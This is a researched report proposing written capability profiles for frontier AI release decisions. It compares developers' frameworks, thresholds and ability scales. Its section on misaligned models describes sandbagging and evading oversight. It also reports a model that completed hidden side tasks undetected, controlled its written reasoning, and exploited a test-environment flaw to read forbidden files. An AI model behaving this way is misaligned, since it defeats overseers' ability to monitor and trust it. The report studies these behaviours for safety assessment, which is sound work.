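# Written capability profiles as a basis for frontier model release decisions

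## What a capability profile is and what a release decision settles

A written capability profile is a dated document that describes what a particular AI model can and cannot do. For each ability, it gives the test conditions, the evidence, and the testers' level of confidence. It is meant for the people who decide on the release of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) and for people who want to check that decision. The term is descriptive, and the document is still a proposal. Developers already write most of its parts, but these are scattered across several kinds of publication.

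The proposal responds to a gap in how developers explain their releases. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and conclude that a model is safe enough to release, but readers often cannot tell which statement about the model's abilities supports that conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, examined the reports on several 2025 models and found this gap in most of them. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model scored so high on one test that OpenAI noted the test was becoming less useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still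 placed o3 below the dangerous level, without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion or which scores would have led to a different one.

Google DeepMind said it cleared its model Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model could not yet consistently guide a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon. But the results it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. AI Lab Watch pointed out that readers could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

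The models may well have been safe, and the companies may have had good grounds that they left out. But without knowing those grounds, outsiders cannot test the conclusion or tell when the grounds no longer hold for the next model.

### Release as a choice among forms

People speak of releasing a model as if the answer were yes or no. In practice a developer chooses who gets the model and how. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in its version of April 2026, distinguishes five forms:

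- internal deployment, to Meta's own staff only
- limited deployment, to a few vetted outside parties
- controlled deployment, to a small percentage of product users
- closed release, widely within Meta's products while the company keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to itself
- open release, in which anyone can download the weights

The same abilities carry different risks depending on how a model is released. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further and remove its protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says that, for this reason, it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the company's tests of resistance to misuse. Meta treats a move from closed to open release as grounds for updating its published risk assessment, even if the model is unchanged.

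Two releases in 2026 show how much of a release decision concerns who gets access and with what protections. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations, because it judged that no existing protections were sufficient. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months later the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with protections against misuse in hacking and biology. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 was more capable than anything it had released before, yet it got a wider release than Mythos. OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, and later opened it to the public.

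To choose among such forms, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would matter. The developer can then assess uplift, which is how much the model raises that person's chance of success, or cuts the time or skill needed, compared with not having it. Most developers' policies also set capability thresholds, which are the levels of capability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a different decision. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a capable model can do, such as filters on its output, rules about access and protection of its weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page describes a typical set. Filters pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, while security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

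Developers report this in two main kinds of document. A system card gives test results and safety findings for one model, usually at release. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of overall risk, considering all its models and safeguards together. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model.

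A release decision settles who gets which version of a model and with which safeguards. A capability profile is meant to record how capable the model is, which is a separate question. The answer should not depend on which form of release the developer prefers.

### The fields of an entry

A profile divides a model's abilities into dimensions, such as finding software flaws or planning experiments, and lists one or more entries under each. Each entry makes a single claim and has seven fields. The following example is invented and harmless.

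| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given a written specification and an existing code base, the model completes, without human help, a software task that takes an experienced engineer two working days |
| Level | At least half of attempts succeed |
| Test conditions | Command line, code editor and test runner; no internet; at most 24 hours and $200 of computing per attempt; every attempt counts |
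| Evidence | 40 unpublished tasks with five attempts at each; 124 of the 200 attempts passed hidden checks; three engineers timed every task |
| Confidence | About 85 per cent; the main doubt is that the tasks had clearer specifications than ordinary work |
| Refuting observation | Success in fewer than 40 per cent of attempts on 40 fresh tasks of the same length, under the same conditions |
| Date and model version | 12 October 2026; build 3.1, the candidate for release |

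The testers in this example saw the model succeed in 62 per cent of attempts but claimed only "at least half", because the claim covers two-day software tasks in general and these forty are a sample. The confidence figure also applies to the general claim, so it is lower than the 200 attempts alone would justify. The threshold for refuting the claim is 40 per cent rather than 50 because a model that truly succeeds half the time will sometimes score 46 or 47 per cent on a new set of tasks through bad luck.

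A capability level means little without the test conditions. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. When the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the same model scored about 0.72. Either score could be the right one, depending on whether the user can try again and keep the best result.

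A profile includes the date and model version because developers often keep training a model between the first tests and the release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's review of AI companies, looks at whether the final round of tests used the same version that customers received. It also looks at the tools testers gave the model and the human or AI scores they compared with the results.

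Of the seven fields, the refuting observation is the most conspicuously missing from the reports that AI Lab Watch examined. It complained that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind said what would change their minds. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of existing evaluation reports, found that most leave out who the evaluators were, what conflicts of interest they had and what access to the model they got. It proposed a structured format that sets each key claim beside its justification, similar to a profile entry.

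An entry can also record that a model cannot do something. These entries often matter most for a release decision, since a developer's claim that a model is safe because it is weak depends on them. They are harder to support than entries that record an ability, because a failed test may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the testers did not bring it out.

Company policies already contain claims of roughly this form. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as an early checkpoint. If a model could not do them, the company considered it safe to conclude that the model could not automate AI research either. Meta uses a similar checkpoint, tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, to decide whether a model needs harder tests for loss of human control. Its criterion is whether the model completes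 such tasks "consistently", but it gives no success rate, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model that succeeds six times out of ten has passed. The level field in a profile entry would have to be specific enough to settle this.

### Benchmark tables, system cards and threshold findings

Developers often announce models with a table of benchmark scores, each measuring performance on a fixed set of test tasks. These scores can serve as evidence in a profile entry, but someone still has to write the claim they support. The table for Claude Fable 5.2 lists 49.1 per cent on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, but does not state what kind of software work a model with that score can be trusted to finish. The cybersecurity rows need even more care. In the Fable 5.2 column, the 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench belongs to Mythos 5.2, a version for approved users. Anthropic also notes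 that each company's scores on this test come from different tasks, so readers cannot use the row to compare companies, even though its layout suggests they can.

System cards contain far more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes them as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for newly deployed models, which lets outsiders examine the methods. However, each developer writes them in its own way. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some consisted mostly of benchmark results, others of safety tests or the reasoning behind the release. Even when two companies reported the same benchmark, they often used different tools or settings. A reader who wants to know whether a model can do a particular thing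 may find one answer, several answers obtained under different conditions, or none. Because developers write system cards after testing, when they already know the results, a card alone is not evidence that they would have accepted an unfavourable result.

At the other extreme, a threshold finding reduces a whole domain to a single yes or no. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 and the smaller o4-mini did not reach the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated the company's new models as High in the first two domains but not in the third. Findings like these are useful because requirements follow from them. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a High model needs stronger safeguards before release. But the findings leave out most of what the testers learned, such as whether a model was just under High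 or far below it.

A "yes" can also mean either that a model has a dangerous capability or that the developer could not rule it out. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, which is a weaker statement than saying Astra has them. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise treated a model as over a threshold whenever the company could not show that it was safely below. This rule is sensibly cautious, but a reader who sees only the outcome cannot tell proven danger from unresolved doubt. The confidence field of a profile entry records which one applies. The distinction has come to matter more as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments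 than it would like.

Some findings rest on comparison with an older model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists this among the common kinds of assessment, in which developers infer that a new model poses less risk if it scores consistently lower on biology tests than one already judged safe enough to release. This saves work, but it relies entirely on the earlier judgement. If nobody recorded which abilities that judgement depended on, the new finding lacks that information too.

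### Policies that tie release to tests

Companies began to tie their decisions to test results in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea that year, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the core of the idea "evaluation-gated scaling". A company defines in advance the capability levels that would be too dangerous without further protection. If tests show that a model has reached one, the company adds the protection or holds back further training and release. In October 2023, before an international summit on AI safety, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out such practices for other companies to consider. It recommended defining thresholds through observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would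 agree on whether a model had met them, but noted that the science of testing was too young for such observations to catch every risk. OpenAI published its own framework that December.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Critics whose objections Pistillo collected found many thresholds too vague to trigger anything reliably or to let outsiders verify them. Companies have kept revising their policies. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026 and moved away from binary thresholds. Meta's revision of April 2026 replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as the response to its highest risk level. OpenAI was preparing a new version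 of its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

No standard document is called a "capability profile". OpenAI used the phrase in passing when it wrote that it had fitted GPT-5.6's safeguards to each model's capability profile, but it meant the models' abilities, not a document. The closest existing document is the Capability Report that Anthropic required under its 2025 policy. OpenAI adopted it too, as a footnote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges. Anthropic's staff had to set out the test findings, argue that the model was far enough below the threshold, and recommend what to do about deployment. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then decided. Such a report combines description, argument and recommendation. A profile would contain only the description, so that a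 reader who rejects the developer's argument could still use the facts.

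## Which dangerous capabilities a profile should cover

A profile cannot describe everything a frontier model can do, so the people writing it have to choose its dimensions, which they can do with threat models. They list the steps someone would have to complete to cause a particular harm, ask whether a model could do each step or teach a person to do it, and make each such ability a dimension.

Suppose a gang wants to extort money from a company by locking its files. It has to find a way into the company's network, spread through it before anyone notices, lock the files, persuade the company to pay and move the money out of reach. A model can contribute relatively little to the last step, which depends on bank accounts and accomplices. The other steps involve at least four abilities: finding flaws in software, turning a flaw into a working attack, operating for hours in an unfamiliar network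 without human help, and writing messages that change what people do. A profile would describe each ability once, even though other threat models include it too.

A profile may need separate entries for performing a step and for teaching a user to perform it. A model that can write attack software helps even a user who cannot program. When a model can only explain a laboratory technique, the user still has to carry it out, and how well that goes depends partly on the user's skill.

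Developers already derive their thresholds in roughly this way. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. Meta's earlier policy, which METR quotes, listed five chemical and biological scenarios and gave the attackers' skill or resources in each. A profile has to go one step further and break the harm down into abilities. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological weapons, for example, refers to a rise in expected harm, which no test of a model can measure directly.

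The choice of dimensions matters because an ability missing from the list cannot delay a release. Google DeepMind treats a model that has reached none of its thresholds as acceptable to deploy, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That reasoning holds only if the thresholds cover all such abilities.

### A test for inclusion

Even a few threat models yield dozens of abilities that a profile could cover. A simple test for each one is whether a different result would change the release decision. Chess fails this test, because the release would go ahead even if the model turned out to be much better at it than its developer believed.

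In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners, for cybersecurity work only, mainly because of the model's ability to attack software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a profile that covered only the capabilities in the policy would have omitted the main reason for the restriction.

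No developer has adopted this test for choosing what to describe, but Google DeepMind uses a similar one to decide when to repeat an assessment. When it updates a model, it looks for new or stronger abilities that could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

OpenAI has a stricter test. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI puts some capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet these criteria into a second group, the Research Categories, while it works on threat models and tests for them (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

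If a capability could change the release decision but nobody can yet measure it, the profile can still include it and record both of those facts. If the profile left it out, readers could not tell the omission from a finding of no danger.

The answer to the test also depends on the form of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, explains that the company already treats its recent models as able to help with known biological weapons and protects them accordingly. A slightly higher score on tests of that ability would therefore change little about a release behind filters. If the developer were considering open weights, the same entry in the profile could determine the release decision, because users could remove the protections. Developers should apply the test to every form of release they are considering.

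### The domains in current frameworks

The most common threat models in the twelve company policies that METR compared were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The table below gives three leading developers' current definitions. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, and Google DeepMind's from version 3.1, published in April 2026. OpenAI's date from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying them in August 2026.

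OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use two levels. OpenAI's "High" means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while "Critical" means it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm. Its Tracked Capability Levels, added in April 2026, concern harm that is significant but less than severe.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
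|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked: creates a material risk of significant harm. Both include radiological and nuclear threats |
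| Novel chemical and biological weapons | CB-2: substitutes for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human help | No separate level |
| Cyber offence | No threshold in this policy | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
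| Automated AI research | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
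| Harm by a misaligned model | Is heavily relied on, has wide access and can act covertly, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Not tracked; related abilities are Research Categories | Tracked: understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No threshold in this policy | Moved out of the framework in 2025 | Critical, exploratory: systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |

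**Chemical and biological weapons.** The three companies describe the less skilled attacker in similar terms but measure the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model may add little to what people could do with a 2023 chatbot but a good deal to what they could do with a search engine. A profile avoids this problem by describing what the model can do and leaving the comparison to the judgement of uplift.

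CB-2 is the most useful of these definitions for choosing dimensions because it identifies what most limits an attacker who lacks the model. That is the knowledge of world-leading specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there may be only hundreds, so testers know to look for the abilities such a person would bring. But the definition may be too narrow. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it now considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways the model could help. A profile can guard against this by drawing its dimensions from more than one route to the same harm.

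**Cyber offence.** Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main policy but assesses them, along with radiological and nuclear threats, under a separate framework written to comply with Californian law. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed legislation that would require developers to test for them. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough for the main policy, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

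The events of 2026 support him. Mythos Preview's cyber ability determined who got access to it, and at OpenAI, cyber ability affected a model still in development. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its doubts about Astra, a security incident and rapid progress in its research had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Cyber offence therefore passes the inclusion test, whatever a company's policy says.

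**Automated AI research.** Several of the definitions in this row describe a company's progress rather than a model's ability. In Anthropic's example of its doubling criterion, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for growth of 81 times (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level involves roughly a fivefold speed-up, so a company could far exceed Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's.

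The pace of progress also depends on staff, computing power and luck. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That estimate is important, but readers can't learn from it which parts of the research the model can do. A profile needs entries for the abilities behind the acceleration, such as choosing worthwhile experiments, writing and repairing training code, running a project for days and noticing when a result is wrong.

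**Harm by a misaligned model.** A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold combines the model's abilities with facts about its use, such as how much people rely on it and what it has access to. Only the abilities belong in a profile. Google DeepMind singles out two of them. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of the setting where the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

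OpenAI's Research Categories include sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It deserves its own entry because, if a model can underperform without anyone noticing, its low scores in every other area, such as biology or hacking, are weaker evidence that it lacks those skills.

Current safety arguments rely heavily on these entries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than believed. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An outside tester also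 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not meant to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it shows that a cyber capability can also matter for misalignment.

A model that can deceive is not necessarily inclined to do so. Google DeepMind considers ability and inclination separately, and may accept the risk from a capable model if it is very unlikely to have the inclination. A profile would record the ability and leave the argument about inclination to the developer's safety assessment.

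### The dispute over persuasion

Developers disagree most about whether to cover persuasion. Of the twelve policies METR compared, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed persuasion or manipulation as a threat. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now addresses it through rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

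Google DeepMind still covers persuasion, but says the research is at an early stage and calls its threshold exploratory. The company also expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than other harms and thinks society could defend itself. It gives these as reasons against expensive security for such models, but they are also reasons to doubt that a profile should list persuasion alongside biological weapons.

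The companies are closer in practice than their main policies suggest. The separate framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet legal requirements covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic's main policy has no persuasion threshold, but the company tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. It used a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training and so lets testers measure ability apart from safeguards. The score fell in the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them.

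A profile should still cover persuasion when a result is doubtful, but record the result with low confidence. An entry could state that the model did well at persuading simulated people, but that the test does not show how far this would carry over to real people. The refuting observation could be a trial in which real people barely change their minds.

A single entry on "persuasion" would give readers little information, because a model could be good at changing someone's mind in one open conversation but poor at shifting users' views over weeks without their noticing, or the reverse. These two tasks need separate entries, and running a campaign across many accounts probably needs a third.

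Persuasion passes the inclusion test, mainly because results can affect a developer's safeguards. A stronger result could reasonably lead a developer to tighten its limits on political messaging or monitor more closely for influence campaigns. It is a much weaker reason to delay a release. Google DeepMind sets its threshold at additional harm on a severe scale, and a high score against simulated people cannot show that a model would cause such harm.

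### How finely to divide a domain

Biology is too broad for a single entry in a profile. A model rated "expert" in biology could beat specialists on one test and make a beginner's mistake on another, and neither result would settle whether the rating was right. According to Anthropic, for example, expert testers found Mythos 5.1 very reliable for reviewing scientific literature, but it rarely produced new ideas and sometimes misjudged scale by a factor of ten or more.

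Some company thresholds have the same problem. Microsoft's "High" level for weapons, which METR quotes, applies if a model meaningfully helps a PhD-level expert with a novel threat or a moderately skilled person with a known one. These abilities need different tests, and a reader who sees only "High" cannot tell which one the model has. OpenAI's Critical level for biology also joins two abilities with an "or". *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found no clear mapping from OpenAI's thresholds to specific tests or scores. Narrower entries would make such a mapping easier to write.

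Dividing capabilities too finely also causes problems. A profile with an entry for every test would be as hard to use as the longest system cards, and the few entries that matter for the decision would be easy to miss. It would also contain many errors. If a profile had 200 entries, each with an 85 per cent chance of being correct, about 30 would be wrong, and readers would not know which.

Under the inclusion test, two abilities need separate entries if one could improve without the other and the difference would matter for the decision. Otherwise one entry is enough. The table below shows how this might work for biology. All five abilities are part of ordinary research, and testers can measure them on harmless problems.

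| Ability | What the entry would claim | Why it needs its own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing literature | The model finds and correctly summarises the published work on a question | It saves time for everyone but gives experts little they could not find themselves |
| Planning experiments | The model writes a plan that a specialist judges complete and workable | A plan requires choices that a summary of published work does not |
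| Troubleshooting | The model identifies why an experiment failed from a description or an image | It replaces practical experience, which beginners lack most |
| Computational design | The model predicts how changes to a molecule affect what it does, as well as skilled people can | It depends on programming and data, and matters more for new work than for repeating known work |
| Scientific judgement | The model tells strong ideas from weak ones, gives honest estimates and catches its own mistakes | It is a large part of what leading specialists contribute |

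Anthropic's own tests roughly match parts of this list. Anthropic sorts them by whether they bear on known weapons, novel weapons or both, but several measure a fairly distinct ability. For computational design, it used a task with an existing baseline from 57 skilled people. A crop protection exercise gave evidence about judgement. Five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented plant disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored only marginally higher than the three without, and graders could not reliably tell them apart. However, the specialists noticed a conflict between parts of the plan that the model had failed to point out, a difference that a single biology score would have hidden.

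A profile with about five entries for each of the six domains in the comparison of company definitions would have around thirty entries. Each entry's evidence field could still refer to dozens of tests for readers who want the detail. Planning, using tools and working for long periods without help would appear in almost every domain, because they matter in a laboratory, a computer network and an AI company alike. Google DeepMind calls such capabilities "cross-cutting" and considers them a necessary part of any risk assessment. Describing them once, on a scale of general ability, makes more sense than repeating them in every domain.

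## Describing general ability on common scales

A list of dimensions drawn from threat models covers only the harms that someone thought of. General abilities such as planning also matter for harms that nobody has foreseen. Researchers can describe these abilities by rating how much every test item demands of each one, then inferring the model's level on each ability from the items it gets right and wrong. If the method works, they can also use it to predict results on new tasks, since they can rate a task without running the model on it.

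An ordinary benchmark score is a poor guide to new tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. No one can predict from that score whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard. The score also depends on the mix of problems, so the same model would have scored lower on a harder competition. The authors extend this criticism to safety testing, where people speak of "capability" levels without defining a scale for them.

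### Rating the items

Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric, or scoring guide, for each of 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five are fields of knowledge. The last two are volume, which is how long a task takes a competent person, and atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the model has seen something similar before. They give a separate figure for how hard the answer is to guess.

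Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with three sample items per level. In one well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is not looking, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, each step up a level reduces the number of people who can answer an item to about a tenth. The authors applied this rule to every dimension so that a level 4 in chemistry would be comparable with a level 4 in logic. In the knowledge dimensions, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study.

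They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric, so the whole job would have taken one person roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours. To check the ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 50 items per dimension and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The authors admit that some of the hardest items were beyond the expertise of the people rating them. The ratings are therefore least certain at the top of the scale, the part that matters most for a frontier model.

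### From answers to a level

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on these items. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10 per cent right and the strongest, o1, got 84 per cent. For each model and dimension, the authors plotted the success rate at each demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that separates the ability of the person from the difficulty of the question. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give its standard form, which in the terms used here is:

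P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − demand)))

The slope, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of success falls as items get harder. For a model with an ability of 3.5 and a slope of 2, the exponent on an item of demand 3 is −2 × 0.5 = −1, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. On an item of demand 5, the exponent is −2 × (−1.5) = 3, and the chance is 1/(1 + 20.1), or about 5 per cent.

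A model with an ability of 3.5 can therefore fail some items below level 3.5 and pass some above it. For a release decision, the low end of the curve can matter more than the middle. If a user could make 50 independent attempts at the demand-5 item and recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success would be about 91 per cent. A profile should give the slope as well as the ability figure, because this chance cannot be worked out from the ability figure alone.

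Abilities have an advantage over benchmark scores because they should stay the same when the mix of items changes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average score of 62 per cent on the items used. Zhou and colleagues calculate that filling the test with copies of the level-5 items would lower the average to below 40 per cent but leave the ability at 4.3.

Most items make several demands at once, which complicates this procedure. If a model fails a chemistry problem that also needs difficult algebra, it might have failed only because of the algebra. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep an item for a given dimension only if none of its other demands is higher. This left 3,785 of the 16,108 items for natural science and only about 300 for understanding other minds. The filter gives cleaner curves, but it does not show how a model will do on items with two high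 demands, which many dangerous tasks have.

### How well the levels predict

The simplest way to predict whether a model will succeed at a task is to compare its abilities with the task's demands. If its abilities in four dimensions are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model for each AI model, using each item's demand ratings and how hard its answer was to guess.

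These forecasts were scored by AUROC, the chance that an item the AI model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The hardest trial held back whole benchmarks, so the forecaster had seen nothing from them. The average scores give more weight to the more accurate AI models.

| Forecast | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
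|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Demand ratings, GPT-4o only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand ratings, o1 only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Language model trained on the question text, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings did as well as a forecaster that needs far more compute on familiar tasks, and better on new ones. Their predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary named after the set of rated items, reports that the forecasts were about 88 per cent accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This is a different measure from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 in the 2025 paper, which reflects how well the forecasts ranked items, not how many were correct.

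The o1 row matters most for frontier models. Forecasts for o1 lost more accuracy on new benchmarks than those for GPT-4o, and the other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, harder items would fix the problem, but even harder ones would have to be added as models improve.

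The paper also reports that six of the dimensions gave nearly as much predictive power as the full set, so a profile might need only a handful of general-ability entries alongside its threat-based ones.

### Work that builds on the scales

The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The project page, *ADeLe v1.0*, hosted by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, invites others to add items, levels and dimensions. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test items, which makes testing cheaper. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) translates demand levels into the share of the world's population that would succeed, which would be more concrete for a reader of a profile than "level 4".

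Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extended the method from abilities to propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in particular ways. More ability always helps, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success peaks when the tendency is within a certain range. In their experiments, ability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone.

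Measuring tendencies as well as abilities is promising for safety. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of Zhou's co-authors, who warns readers of a likely bias, also suggests that it could help test whether models are aligned and under control. But the four tendencies tested so far were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. None of these is close to a tendency to deceive or sabotage.

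### Eight dimensions for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) is the fullest attempt to turn the method into a practical profile. It aims to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. The researchers started with 18 abilities of their own, including several kinds of memory, planning and social understanding, and used two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate how much each item demanded each ability. The two models' ratings differed too much on two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped them. They merged the remaining 16 into eight dimensions because items that demanded one ability often demanded certain others as well. The final set had 19,535 items.

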